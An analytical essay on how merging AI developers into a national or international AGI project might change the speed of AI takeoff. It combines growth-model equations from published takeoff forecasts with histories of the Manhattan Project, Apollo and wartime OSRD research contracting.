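# Pooled national and international AGI projects and the speed of AI takeoff

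## What takeoff models assume about who builds AI, and what pooling would change

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly matching human researchers to far surpassing them. Writers on AI risk have argued about its length at least since Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), because the length determines how much warning people get and how many developers are still competing at the end. Laws, safety research and slower competitors could all catch up over several decades, but probably not over a few months.

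Most attempts to quantify takeoff borrow from the economics of growth. Research effort produces better AI, better AI does some of the research, and the equations track how fast this feedback loop runs. Modellers nearly always simplify by treating all the research as the work of one organisation, with one stock of compute (the processing power that trains and runs AI models), one body of researchers and one set of ideas. This single-developer assumption is plainly false of the present industry, in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others compete for researchers and keep many of their results to themselves.

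That assumption would be much closer to the truth if one or more governments pooled the developers' compute, staff and results in one project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a programme in the style of the Manhattan Project its top recommendation (Berg and Ho 2025, *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*). How much faster such a project would move than the separate firms depends on a few quantities, most of which are already in the takeoff models.

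### The start of takeoff and its steepness

Takeoff involves both when AI systems begin to do most of the work of AI research and how fast capabilities improve once they do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. In 2023, Tom Davidson built one of the first detailed takeoff models for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He found that if the amount of computation AGI requires is held fixed, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner, because weaker systems have already spent years speeding up the research.

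Researchers also define the start and end of takeoff differently. Davidson measures from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. His simulations give a median of about three years, with the middle 80% of runs ranging from under one year to more than twelve. That whole interval comes before the point where most people would say AI has overtaken humans. He expects the next step, from AGI to systems far better than people at nearly everything, to take less than a year. His full-length *Takeoff speeds report* also distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in effects on the world, which regulation or a shortage of physical equipment could hold back for decades.

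His dates are now more outdated than his reasoning about speed. He published a median of 2043 for full automation, but compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later forecast by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios, reports that his model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s when run with newer data.

A merger of developers would mainly change when takeoff starts if it happens while people still do the research, but it would make takeoff faster if it happens once AI systems do the research.

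### Who the developer is in three models

Davidson calculates the size of the world's largest training run by multiplying three numbers: the quality of the algorithms, the operations that a dollar buys, and the dollars spent on the run. The last of these is worldwide spending on AI computation multiplied by the fraction that goes to the largest run. The run therefore belongs to one developer, but it draws on global spending on chips, human labour in hardware and software research across the world, and a share of global compute, rising to about 20%, on which AI systems work as software researchers. In the model, whoever trains the largest run can use every algorithm that anyone has found.

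Davidson's takeoff model already includes one effect of pooling, the concentration of chips, without any merger. He guessed in 2023 that the largest training run's share of the world's AI computation could grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. In the model, this share triples each year once investors "wake up" to the value of AI, until it reaches a cap. This concentration is a main reason why some of his simulated takeoffs last less than a year. He lists as a limitation that the framework "doesn't model actors' incentives to invest in training runs and AI R&D". Instead, he assumes growth rates for the years before and after investors wake up, and calls them hacky.

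*GATE* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, models the whole world economy with one decision-maker in charge. Each year this "social planner" divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research. It also divides the existing chips between training new models and running old ones. All quantities are world totals, and the planner controls the largest training run. Epoch AI chose this set-up partly to avoid arbitrary choices about market structure. *GATE* acknowledges that the planner "abstracts away from real-world market structures and strategic behavior among AI firms". It adds that this may get the pace of progress wrong, since actual laboratories compete, and that the model cannot show how a more concentrated market would change a firm's decision to release a system early or hold it back.

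*GATE* has an optional setting in which the planner undervalues research by a chosen factor. This represents how a firm invests too little in research because it cannot capture all the benefit of its own discoveries. The setting accounts for that difference between a planner and a market, but not for duplicated work, such as four laboratories each spending six months finding the same trick.

The AI Futures Project models a single firm, one "AGI project" with its own programmers, researchers and compute, going through three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, which can replace "the project's entire coding staff". The second ends when an AI matches the best human researcher in "research taste", the judgement needed to choose experiments and learn from them. In the third, the AI systems improve themselves, and the simulations range from a takeoff of months to one that fizzles until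 more compute arrives. With the settings chosen by Eli Lifland, a co-author, the model gives a 26% chance that going from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes under a year. Lifland's own judgement puts the chance at 30%, in part because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and chip production.

Even this model takes one input from the whole industry. Its forecast for the Automated Coder starts from a trend measured by METR, a research organisation that tests models from several companies to estimate the length of tasks AI systems can complete. The staff and chips that later accelerate the trend belong to one project.

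### The equation underneath

Davidson and Epoch use the same law for progress in software, which economists first wrote down for economic growth in general:

growth rate of S = k · R^λ · S^(−β)

S is software efficiency, the amount of useful work done per unit of raw computation. If S doubles, the same chips train models as though there were twice as many of them. R is research input, which combines researchers (human or AI) and compute for experiments. The constant k converts research input into progress, and modellers choose it so that the equation matches the pace they observe.

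A positive exponent β means that ideas get harder to find, so each gain makes the next one slower. Epoch, which calls this exponent φ, uses 0.32, which means every doubling of S cuts the growth rate by about a fifth.

The exponent λ matters most for pooling. It measures how well research runs in parallel. Multiplying the research input by n multiplies the pace of progress by n^λ, so if λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice λ is below 1, because people duplicate one another's work or wait for the same result before continuing. Davidson ranks this penalty third among the parameters that most affect takeoff speed, after the computation that AGI requires and the distance between partly capable AI and AGI.

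The evidence for this important parameter is thin. *GATE* "weakly" anchors to a central value of about 0.4 for human researchers, and Epoch considers a range from 0.25 to 1. The central value comes from a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues of Stockfish, a chess program, for which they had by far the best data. Stockfish resembles a pooled project in one respect, since it is open-source and its contributors see one another's work, much as the staff of a merged project would. In most other respects, a chess engine project is very different from a laboratory with a hundred thousand chips and a queue of people who want to use them.

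Epoch's default for λ is lower, at 0.14, but that figure applies to money. Epoch estimates that extra research spending produces a much smaller increase in research labour, so it multiplies 0.4 by 0.35. A merger brings in people who already work in the field, so 0.4 is the better guide here. Using 0.14 to model pooling would imply that four merged developers go only 1.2 times as fast as one.

### Merging developers that kept secrets

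Suppose that n developers of equal size have reached the same software level, each with research input R, and have told one another nothing. A government merges them, and the new project has input nR. (If the developers are unequal, n is the pooled input divided by what the largest of them had alone.) To find how long an advance from software level S₀ to S₁ takes, collect the terms in S on one side of the equation and the terms in R on the other, and add up over time:

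(S₁^β − S₀^β) / β = k · ∫ R^λ dt

The left side is the amount of research required, which is the same for every project. The right side is the research done so far, which accumulates n^λ times as fast in the merged project.

If inputs stay fixed, one developer needs (S₁^β − S₀^β) / (β · k · R^λ) years, and a pool of n developers needs that time divided by n^λ. A pool of four is therefore four times as fast with λ = 1, twice as fast with λ = 0.5, and about one and a half times as fast with λ = 0.3. A higher β lengthens both times by the same factor, so it doesn't change the speedup from pooling.

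Real developers keep hiring and buying chips, so we can model each one's input as growing at a steady rate g, with R = R₀ · e^(gt). The research clock for a single developer is then k · R₀^λ · (e^(λgt) − 1) / (λg), and the pool's is n^λ times that. Once e^(λgt) is much larger than 1, the −1 is negligible. Since n^λ · e^(λgt) = e^(λg(t + ln(n)/g)), the pool is then where a separate developer would be ln(n)/g years later, and it keeps that head start from then on.

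λ has dropped out of that formula, which looks odd at first. The reason is that on the day of the merger the project gets a research budget that ordinary growth would have given the largest developer anyway, ln(n)/g years later. Afterwards both budgets grow at the same rate. A low λ makes each extra researcher worth less, but it also makes a year of growth worth less, and the two effects cancel.

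λ does determine how long the head start takes to build up from zero on the day of the merger. If research input quadruples every year, the head start of a four-developer pool settles at exactly one year. For this case, the last column of the table gives the time from the merger until the pool is six months ahead of a developer that has been growing steadily for a long time.

| λ | Pace of a pool of four | A stretch of progress that takes one developer 12 months | Time until the pool is six months ahead |
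|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 3 months | 3.5 months |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 6 months | 9 months |
| 0.4 | 1.7 times | 7 months | 12 months |
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 8 months | 17 months |

At a plausible λ, a merger a year before takeoff would bring the start of takeoff forward by about six months, half the eventual gain.

The higher the growth rate g of inputs, the less a merger is worth. Compute for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. Human research labour grows far more slowly. Davidson put its growth at some 20% a year in 2023, rising to 25% after the awakening. If labour were the only input, four merged developers would be heading for a head start of five or six years. At λ = 0.4, however, they would need more than five years to get halfway there, and by then the question would probably be moot. Research uses both inputs, so the true head start lies somewhere between the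 compute-only and labour-only figures.

The derivation omits an immediate gain that pooling might bring. Secretive developers at the same level of S may have reached it through different ideas, so sharing their work could move the merged project ahead at once. The gain could range from zero, if they had all found the same ideas, to ln(n)/g, which would put the project where it would have been had they worked together from the beginning. The derivation also omits the months of disruption that a merger causes, which would slow the project.

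Now let AI systems do the research. The number of AI researchers that a developer can run depends on its compute, C, and on S, since better algorithms get more work out of the same chips. With R proportional to C · S, the equation becomes

growth rate of S = k · C^λ · S^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, progress accelerates on its own. If λ is smaller, progress slows down unless more chips arrive. Epoch's values of 0.4 for λ and 0.32 for β fall just on the accelerating side, and their ratio of 1.25 matches Davidson's estimate that each doubling of cumulative software research has brought about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. A shortage of compute for experiments could still make progress slow down, because better software increases the number of AI researchers but not the number of chips they can run experiments on. The AI Futures Project expects such a shortage, and in its model the gains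 from automated coding fade as an AGI project runs short of compute for experiments.

Merging n stocks of compute multiplies the pace of progress at every level of S by n^λ. As with fixed inputs, the time needed to cover any given stretch therefore shrinks by a factor of n^λ, provided that the chip supply changes little in the meantime, which is a fair approximation for a takeoff of a few months. Whether progress explodes or fizzles depends on λ and β, not on the merger. The merger also saves less time in absolute terms when takeoff would have been fast anyway. At λ = 0.4, a takeoff that would take one developer two years would take a pool of four about fourteen months, while a three-month takeoff would shrink to about seven weeks.

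By this stage human staff hardly affect the calculation, because AI systems supply the labour and the amount of labour depends on how many chips there are to run them. Before takeoff, a government would gain something by merging the laboratories' researchers without pooling their chips.

*GATE* seems to describe a pooled project already, since one planner runs everything. But it sets k by solving its equation backwards from the pace of software progress at the start of 2025, about 70% a year, and worldwide research spending of $5 billion. That progress came from a divided industry. If the laboratories were repeating one another's work, k already reflects that waste, and a real merger would raise k by a factor of up to n^λ. So the forecast is for a world roughly as divided as the one Epoch measured, even though the planner nominally controls everything. The same holds for Davidson's model,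 which he fitted to past spending and past progress. Pooling is easier to represent in the AI Futures Project's model, by multiplying the one project's staff and compute by n.

### What changes if ideas leak

The argument so far assumed that developers keep their results secret. At the opposite extreme, every result reaches every developer at once. Each developer then benefits from everyone's research, so the equation already contains nR before any merger, and merging doesn't change the growth of S. A merger would still provide more compute for the largest runs. A single project can put n times as many chips into one training run as any of its parts could, which increases one of the three factors in Davidson's product and leaves the other two unchanged. This is a one-off gain worth ln(n)/g years, where g is now the growth rate of the largest run. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone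 would give the largest US project four to five times its compute, and they put the gain at about a year. The formula gives the same result when runs grow fourfold annually.

Most people would place the real industry somewhere between complete secrecy and full sharing. Researchers change employers, some results still appear in papers, and engineers can learn a fair amount from a competitor's product. Suppose a share s of every developer's research reaches the others. Each then works with an effective input of R · (1 + s(n − 1)), and a merger speeds up software progress by a factor of (n / (1 + s(n − 1)))^λ. For four developers at λ = 0.4, that factor is 1.7 if they share nothing and 1.2 if half of their research reaches the others. A critic who thinks the leading laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart in what they know therefore has good reason to expect little from merging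 their research staff.

That objection is weaker for takeoff itself than for the years before it. A six-month delay before a good idea reaches other laboratories hardly matters over five years of steady progress, but in a six-month takeoff the idea arrives only when the takeoff is over. The *Takeoff speeds report* makes a related point about fast takeoff in general: progress has less time to spread, so fewer developers stay relevant. Ideas also leak when researchers change employers, which AI systems doing the research would not do. A merger might therefore speed up software progress rather little while people are in charge of the research, but provide close to its full n^λ gain once AI systems take over.

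### When a single-developer model would fit

A real project would behave like the developer in these models if it pooled its compute, shared its results internally, allocated resources centrally, and had no serious outside rival. A project can meet one or two of these conditions without meeting the rest.

Pooled compute should count only the compute that researchers can use. If a government brought every large data centre under one authority, most of the chips might still be busy answering customers' requests, and the n in the formulas would then be much smaller than the announced total suggests. Sharing results is also difficult in a project that has to guard against spies. If security rules stop teams from seeing one another's work, the merger preserves the secrecy it was supposed to end, and the gain from sharing falls towards zero.

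A pooled project also needs someone to allocate its chips. In *GATE*, a planner compares every use of a chip and picks the best. A merged project with three rival groups, each promised its own cluster, would go on duplicating work. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, expects some racing between teams even inside a single project. It also argues that such a project would be more bureaucratic and that fewer projects could mean less innovation. In the equation, these effects would lower λ and k. Neither has to fall far to offset the gain from pooling. At λ = 0.4, a pool of four gains a factor of 1.7, so a loss of a little over 40% in k would cancel it.

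The condition about rivals is the one that a national project is least able to meet. Forethought agrees that combining Western compute would by itself speed up AGI development, but warns that China might respond by centralising its own developers, trying harder to steal the results, or blockading Taiwan to slow the American project. The formula ln(n)/g compares a project with what its largest member would have achieved alone, not with a project in another country. By the same reasoning, a rival that merges m developers gains ln(m)/g. If the rival's industry was more fragmented, m is larger than n, and if its inputs also grow no faster, the country that pooled first ends up with a smaller lead than it had before.

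## The Manhattan Project and Apollo: one programme with first call on national resources

People who propose a pooled AI project most often cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. Apollo, which landed Americans on the Moon in 1969, usually comes next. Each had a single owner, a single goal and a government willing to let it take what it needed from the rest of the economy. But neither began as a set of rich companies already racing towards the same goal, so it is harder to infer from their speed what a merger of AI developers would gain.

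### From scattered laboratories to one programme

*The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), the Department of Energy's official history, puts the first US federal spending on uranium research at $6,000, in February 1940. University laboratories did most of the work, with money from private foundations. In May 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee advised that a bomb was possible, but certainly not before 1945.

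A British report changed minds in Washington about the atomic bomb two years before the two countries merged their programmes. In July 1941 Vannevar Bush, who ran President Roosevelt's science office, received a draft from the MAUD Committee, which Britain had set up to study whether a bomb was feasible. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily, would be enough, and that a bomb could be ready in about two years. Bush took the findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941 and got permission to find out whether a bomb could be built and at what cost. Roosevelt kept the decision on production for himself. In January 1942, after the United States had entered the war, he returned Bush's follow-up report with a handwritten "OK".

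Once the work needed factories as well as laboratories, Bush arranged for the Army's Corps of Engineers to take over construction. The Corps set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942, but its first commander put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once, and nobody had the authority to settle disputes between the Army and Bush's office. On 17 September the Army put Leslie Groves, the engineer who had built the Pentagon, in charge of the whole project. Within two days he had secured the site and higher priority for scarce materials. On 28 December Roosevelt approved full-scale plants at an initial cost of $500 million.

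Groves could get materials quickly because of the wartime priority system. The War Production Board, the agency that controlled American industry during the war, attached ratings to orders, and manufacturers had to fill higher-rated orders first. According to the Manhattan District's own history (1947), the project as a whole had a fairly ordinary rating, which was AA-3 in July 1942, AA-2X in March 1943 and AA-1 only in July 1944. The rating was deliberately kept low to avoid attracting attention. From 26 September 1942, however, the project could use the top rating, AAA, for any particular order that justified it. It also got high priority for machine tools and hundreds of special directives that kept its orders moving through other firms' factories. The district's historians thought that the project could not have succeeded without this priority. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science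 & History's *James B. Conant's Interview*, recorded in 1965, James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's deputy, described the AAA rating as one of the project's turning points. Berg and Ho compare the rating to the president's present powers under the Defense Production Act, which lets him make firms put defence contracts first.

Britain's programme was the last to join. Early in 1943 the Americans, who by then were doing most of the work, sharply cut the information they shared with the British. Churchill objected, and in August 1943 he and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement. The two countries promised not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without each other's consent. The American president would decide what commercial benefit Britain could get from the work after the war. British scientists then moved to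 American sites, including the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, which ended America's four-year lead when it tested its first bomb in 1949.

Very few people controlled the Manhattan Project. Roosevelt left broad policy to a group of five: Bush, Conant, the vice president, the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine, 2009), a Congressional Research Service comparison, reports that the secretary of war discouraged members of Congress who asked about the project. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department something close to a blank cheque while remaining, in Groves's account, completely in the dark. Gosling considers this secrecy an advantage because it let Groves make decisions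 quickly without weighing the politics. That speed depended on excluding nearly everyone who might have objected, so in an AI project the secrecy would also be a drawback.

### Duplicating work on purpose

The Manhattan Project cut out some duplicated work, but it also paid for several ways of getting bomb material at the same time. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by tiny differences in weight. One method pushed uranium gas through a porous barrier (gaseous diffusion), another bent a beam of charged particles in a magnetic field (electromagnetic separation), and a third spun the gas in a centrifuge. Another route avoided separating uranium by making plutonium in a nuclear reactor.

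In May 1942 the scientific leaders recommended pushing all four methods towards production, because they couldn't tell which would win and had more money than time. Their doubt was justified. In November 1942 they cancelled the centrifuge, which had received much of the early funding for isotope separation, after repeated breakdowns in trial runs. That same month they ranked gaseous diffusion below the other two surviving methods, but within weeks a review committee moved it to the top. The MAUD report was good on the bomb itself, but it had recommended gaseous diffusion and dismissed the other methods.

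If the Americans had followed that advice, they would have depended entirely on a barrier that nobody yet knew how to make. The dismissed methods were essential. Plutonium went into the bomb tested in July 1945 and the one dropped on Nagasaki, and the electromagnetic plant did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb. In 1944 Groves even had a plant built at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, for thermal diffusion, a method of separating uranium with heat that the government's uranium committee had set aside in 1940. By 1945 the three enrichment plants were working in series, with partly enriched uranium passing from one to the next.

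Pursuing several routes at once was worth the money because it raised the chance that at least one would deliver in time. If each of three routes had an independent, even chance of success, at least one would succeed seven times in eight, compared with half the time for a single route. The real gain was smaller because the routes drew on the same scarce labour and materials, so their chances weren't independent.

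The parallelisation exponent λ in the takeoff models combines two kinds of parallel work that can be distinguished in this history. When several laboratories make the same discovery, most of their effort is wasted. Trying different approaches to a problem that no one knows how to solve, however, protects against the failure of any one of them. A pooled AI project would gain from ending the first kind of work, but it would lose that protection if it also settled on one approach. The Manhattan Project inherited its variety of approaches from universities that had been working separately: Columbia on gaseous diffusion, Berkeley on electromagnetic separation, Virginia on the centrifuge and Chicago on the reactor. Competition between them continued inside the project, and Gosling thinks it added to the urgency.

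Groves also saved time by overlapping stages of the work. He took gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and the reactor directly from the laboratory to full-size plants, without the pilot plants that manufacturers would normally build first. As a result, the big plants shut down intermittently and needed constant troubleshooting when they started up.

### The switch to implosion

The strongest evidence that central control itself saved time comes from 1944. The original plan was to set off both the uranium and plutonium bombs by firing one piece of material into another inside a gun barrel, creating a mass large enough to sustain a chain reaction. That spring, measurements at Los Alamos showed that plutonium made in a reactor contained too much plutonium-240, a form that splits spontaneously and gives off neutrons. Those neutrons would start the reaction before the two pieces had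 fully met, and the bomb would blow itself apart with very little force.

The other option was implosion, in which explosives surrounding a ball of plutonium go off at the same instant and squeeze it until it is dense enough to explode. Implosion is much faster than a gun, but the inward push has to be almost perfectly even, and nobody had ever made explosives do that. A small group at Los Alamos had worked on the idea since 1943 without much support. In July 1944 Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, gave up on the plutonium gun, and in August he reorganised the laboratory around implosion. The test in New Mexico took place less than a year later, on 16 July 1945.

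A single project could make this switch because one director could move hundreds of people between problems within weeks, and because work continued in the meantime on the uranium bomb, for which the gun design still worked. A separate plutonium developer would have had to solve implosion with its own staff, or its reactors would have lost their purpose. Still, the switch happened within a single laboratory, and a large AI company can already move its researchers in the same way.

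### What the two programmes cost

The bomb ultimately cost about $2.2 billion, roughly fifteen times the early estimate of $148 million. Most of the money went on plants, not research. Stine compares the project with Apollo on the same measures. The figures for NASA as a whole come from *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2023), a working paper on the economic effects of the space race. The Manhattan workforce figure is the usual historical estimate for mid-1944.

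| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Years of funding | 1942–46 | 1960–73 |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% (all of NASA: 4.4%) |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% (all of NASA: over 0.7%) |
| Peak workforce | about 130,000 | over 400,000 (all of NASA) |

The 0.8% of GDP often given for Apollo is the figure for all of NASA, including its satellites and science missions, and Berg and Ho use it that way when they scale a hypothetical AI project to the two programmes. Apollo alone took about the same share of GDP at its peak as the Manhattan Project did.

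Apollo pooled resources much more loosely. Congress created NASA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, and in May 1961 President Kennedy committed the country to a Moon landing within the decade. NASA wrote the plan and paid aerospace companies to carry it out, rather than taking over the industry. By 1965 it had 34,300 employees and 376,700 contractor staff. It also hedged less than Groves had. In 1962 it chose one way of reaching the surface, a small lander that would separate from its mother ship in lunar orbit, and dropped the alternatives. The landing came in July 1969, eight years after Kennedy's speech.

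NASA's funding had begun to fall well before then. Its share of federal spending rose from 0.9% in 1961 to 4.4% in 1966, fell to 1.9% by 1970, and stayed between 0.75% and 1% from 1975 until the end of the century. Part of the fall came because the expensive rockets and spacecraft already existed by the late 1960s, but NASA's share never recovered. A national AI project that followed this pattern could expect a few years of exceptional funding, which might be enough for a short takeoff but not for one that lasted a decade.

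### Did the space race make industry more productive?

Supporters of new national projects often say that Apollo paid for itself through the technology it spread. The economists Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley tested this for manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992. NASA gave its contracts to places that were already good at the relevant work and might have grown without them. To account for this, Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify the skills a space programme needed, then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already had them. They compared growth in these places with growth elsewhere, before and after the space race began.

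Companies that won NASA money increased their employment and capital by 35% to 50%, but Kantor and Whalley (2025) detected no gains in other industries in the same county or in neighbouring counties. The funded companies did not become noticeably more productive, even by the early 1990s. The published article, *Moonshot*, describes the economic effects as modest. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), Whalley said that each dollar of spending raised output by about 30 cents. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches, compares this with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. The 2023 working paper's estimate of $1.60 is out of date.

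Their method would miss some benefits because it covers only manufacturing, leaving out NASA's own research centres, the universities and anything that spread abroad. It also doesn't test whether the programme reached the Moon sooner than a less concentrated effort would have.

Kantor's explanation is more relevant to takeoff. He thinks the space race combined existing ideas and sped up their development without adding much new knowledge. An AI project that spent its money scaling up known techniques might similarly reach a set target early without making research more efficient. The comparison fails once AI systems can do research, though, because better models would then help build their successors, which Moon rockets could not do.

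### How far the precedent carries over to AI

By 1942 physicists understood in outline how a bomb would work, but they were less certain than popular accounts suggest. In 1939 Enrico Fermi, who later built the first reactor, worried that a bomb might be a "chimera". In late 1941 estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from two kilograms to a hundred. DuPont, the chemical company that built the plutonium plants, thought mass production by 1945 was possible but unlikely. Groves told it to go ahead on 1 December 1942, the day before Fermi's reactor first sustained a chain reaction. A government might well fund an AGI project with similarly uncertain prospects.

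A pooled AGI project would have much more trouble defining its target than the Manhattan Project or Apollo did. In April 1945, Groves could estimate in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) that each bomb would equal 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT, and anyone could see whether a bomb had gone off. Apollo's test was whether the astronauts came back from the Moon. People still argue about what would count as AGI, and nobody knows how much computation it requires.

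Stine's report adds a third case, federal energy research after the oil shocks of the 1970s. This research cost $118 billion in 2008 dollars over 35 years, more than the bomb or Apollo, and most people judge it less successful. Stine points to its several, partly conflicting goals and to the need to sell its products on the open market, whereas the government was the customer for bombs and Moon landings. AI also has several partly conflicting goals and products that must sell on the open market, but those products already sell extremely well.

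The commercial market also changes what a government could do once it had the project. In *Against historic normalization* (3 October 2026), the economic historian Adam Tooze argues that the difference between AI and the Manhattan Project is political economy. He repeats a colleague's remark that winding down the bomb project would not have caused a stock market crash, and thinks stopping the AI boom now might well cause one.

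The largest difference affecting speed, though, is the level of spending at the start. In December 1941 one of the leading American laboratories in the field, Ernest Lawrence's at Berkeley, received $400,000 to continue its work. A year later Roosevelt approved more than a thousand times as much for the whole project. Most of the acceleration came from new money and materials, and only some from putting the scientists under one command. The leading AI developers already have the money, so a merger would mostly rearrange existing spending, and it would be a mistake to expect a wartime jump in speed from that. The US government has also sped up research without merging teams, by paying many separate ones, as it did for other wartime research and for Covid vaccines.

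### The argument over nuclear analogies

Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons had reached the US government by February 2025, when the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, published in September 2026, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons argues that such analogies are misdirecting policy. She identifies three parts of the comparison that analysts have neglected: who has the authority to act, how safety works in each field, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She concludes that the US government needs time and space to deal with the many threats from advanced AI.

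An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of the leading AI companies decide more or less alone whether to release models that could eventually hurt millions of people if somebody misused them. She thinks the analogy is useful to the extent that it draws attention to the danger of leaving such decisions to one person. But the military keeps its nuclear weapons, while AI companies release their models to the public, which has no nuclear equivalent.

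Other critics focus on control. According to Digi24's *Norocul se poate epuiza*, a Romanian news report on an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, governments can track and count nuclear material, but anyone with a copy of an AI model can duplicate and adapt it. States built the bomb, whereas companies with strong commercial motives build AI. The essay also warns that no event like Hiroshima has persuaded the public that AI is dangerous, and that people remember nuclear arms control as more successful than it was.

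Defenders of the analogy can concede nearly all of this and still find the comparison useful. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Companies Could Learn Safety Lessons from the History of Nuclear Weapons* accepts that state ownership made nuclear technology easier to regulate, but finds a close parallel in the diplomacy. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan as a way of locking in the American lead. China has responded to recent calls for an AI slowdown in much the same way. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came into force only in 1970.

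Defenders of the Manhattan Project comparison can also say that critics are mostly answering a different question. Whether AI is like a bomb matters for treaties and inspections, but a government's ability to run an AI project the way Leslie Groves ran his depends on money, priority for materials and someone with the power to decide, even when the product is software. Private ownership isn't a decisive objection either, since companies such as DuPont built and operated much of the Manhattan Project under contract.

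I find this answer persuasive about organisation, but it doesn't address Gibbons's worry about authority. A pooled AI project would move release decisions from several company heads to one office, quite possibly the president's. Gibbons notes that most Americans are uncomfortable with giving one person that power over nuclear weapons, and that members of Congress have introduced a bill to limit it.

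## Wartime research contracts and Operation Warp Speed: speed without a merger

The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the wartime agency run by Vannevar Bush, paid for the early work on uranium and handed it to the Army in May 1943. It also funded radar, rockets, penicillin, malaria drugs and dozens of other lines of research, mostly through contracts with companies and universities that stayed separate. The US government used a similar method in 2020 to get Covid vaccines. Both programmes moved very fast, so they help show how much a crash programme's speed depends on putting everyone into one organisation.

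### How OSRD bought research

Bush began in June 1940 with a committee of eight. He had few precedents, because the federal government then paid for almost no outside research except in agriculture. *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat 2022) describes how the system worked. The committee surveyed universities' staff and equipment, then gave each problem to whoever could start with the fewest new people and buildings. Contracts stated the goal in general terms and left the method to the researchers. OSRD could review a project within a week, and teams usually started on a letter of intent, weeks or months before the contract was signed.

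OSRD's spending rose from $6.2 million in the first year to $142.5 million in the third. By the end it had spent about $536 million, or over $9 billion in 2022 dollars, through more than 2,500 contracts. Several companies refused the first contracts because the terms let the government decide who would own any patents. OSRD then offered companies first claim to their inventions and took a free licence for military use. It usually kept ownership where it had paid for a whole new laboratory.

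OSRD's scientists, the armed services and the Allies proposed ideas, and Bush made the final decisions on weapons research. He asked first whether a project would help win the current war, which put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets. Good scientists were scarcer than money, so OSRD ranked its projects to decide which ones got them, with radar, fission and penicillin near the top. When nobody knew which approach would work, OSRD funded several at once, as it did with uranium.

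The medical branch held meetings for its researchers and circulated progress reports, but security rules let each weapons division learn from the others only what its work required.

### Penicillin and radar

OSRD helped competing drug companies cooperate on penicillin. In 1941 Howard Florey, whose Oxford laboratory had first purified the drug, came to the United States because he couldn't get enough made in Britain to test it properly. An Agriculture Department laboratory knew how to grow mould in quantity, and OSRD brought it together with four drug companies, Merck, Squibb, Pfizer and Lederle. The companies paid for their own work. OSRD supplied evidence that the drug worked, passed technical information between them and negotiated waivers from antitrust law, which might otherwise have stopped them from cooperating. It also organised clinical testing for all of them, eventually on over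 10,000 patients. The War Production Board helped the companies get equipment and later recruited 20 firms to build large plants.

In 1942 the companies made 40 million units of penicillin a month, enough to treat about 40 people. By June 1945 they were making nearly 650 billion a month, enough for about 650,000.

For radar, by contrast, Bush's committee put most of the research into one new laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in late 1940. The laboratory grew from about 20 scientists to nearly 4,000 staff. When someone suggested that it had become too big and that its work should be divided among universities, the committee refused because it thought a split would reduce efficiency and create problems with security and coordination.

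Gross and Sampat attribute the difference to the kind of problem. The parts of a radar set have to work together, so they are hard to develop separately. Any laboratory can test a malaria drug, however, and OSRD supported animal tests of more than 14,000 compounds at companies and universities around the country. Even in radar, OSRD didn't merge the industry. Companies such as Bell Labs and General Electric kept their own engineers, supplied components and exchanged staff with the laboratory.

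MIT claimed in 1946 that the project had advanced knowledge of radar by 25 years in five years. MIT had run the laboratory, so its assessment was not neutral.

### What the research did after the war

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, measured OSRD's long-run effect on American invention. They grouped US patents from 1930 to 1970 into clusters by technology and county, such as communications in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the home of the radar laboratory. They calculated the share of each cluster's patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD-funded work, then compared the growth of clusters with higher and lower shares before and after the war.

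Before 1940 these clusters grew in parallel. In those with larger OSRD shares, patenting jumped during the war, fell back when it ended and then climbed for decades. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20% more patents by 1960 and 30% more by 1970. In Middlesex County, communications patents rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, returned to their prewar level and by 1965 were more than ten times that level.

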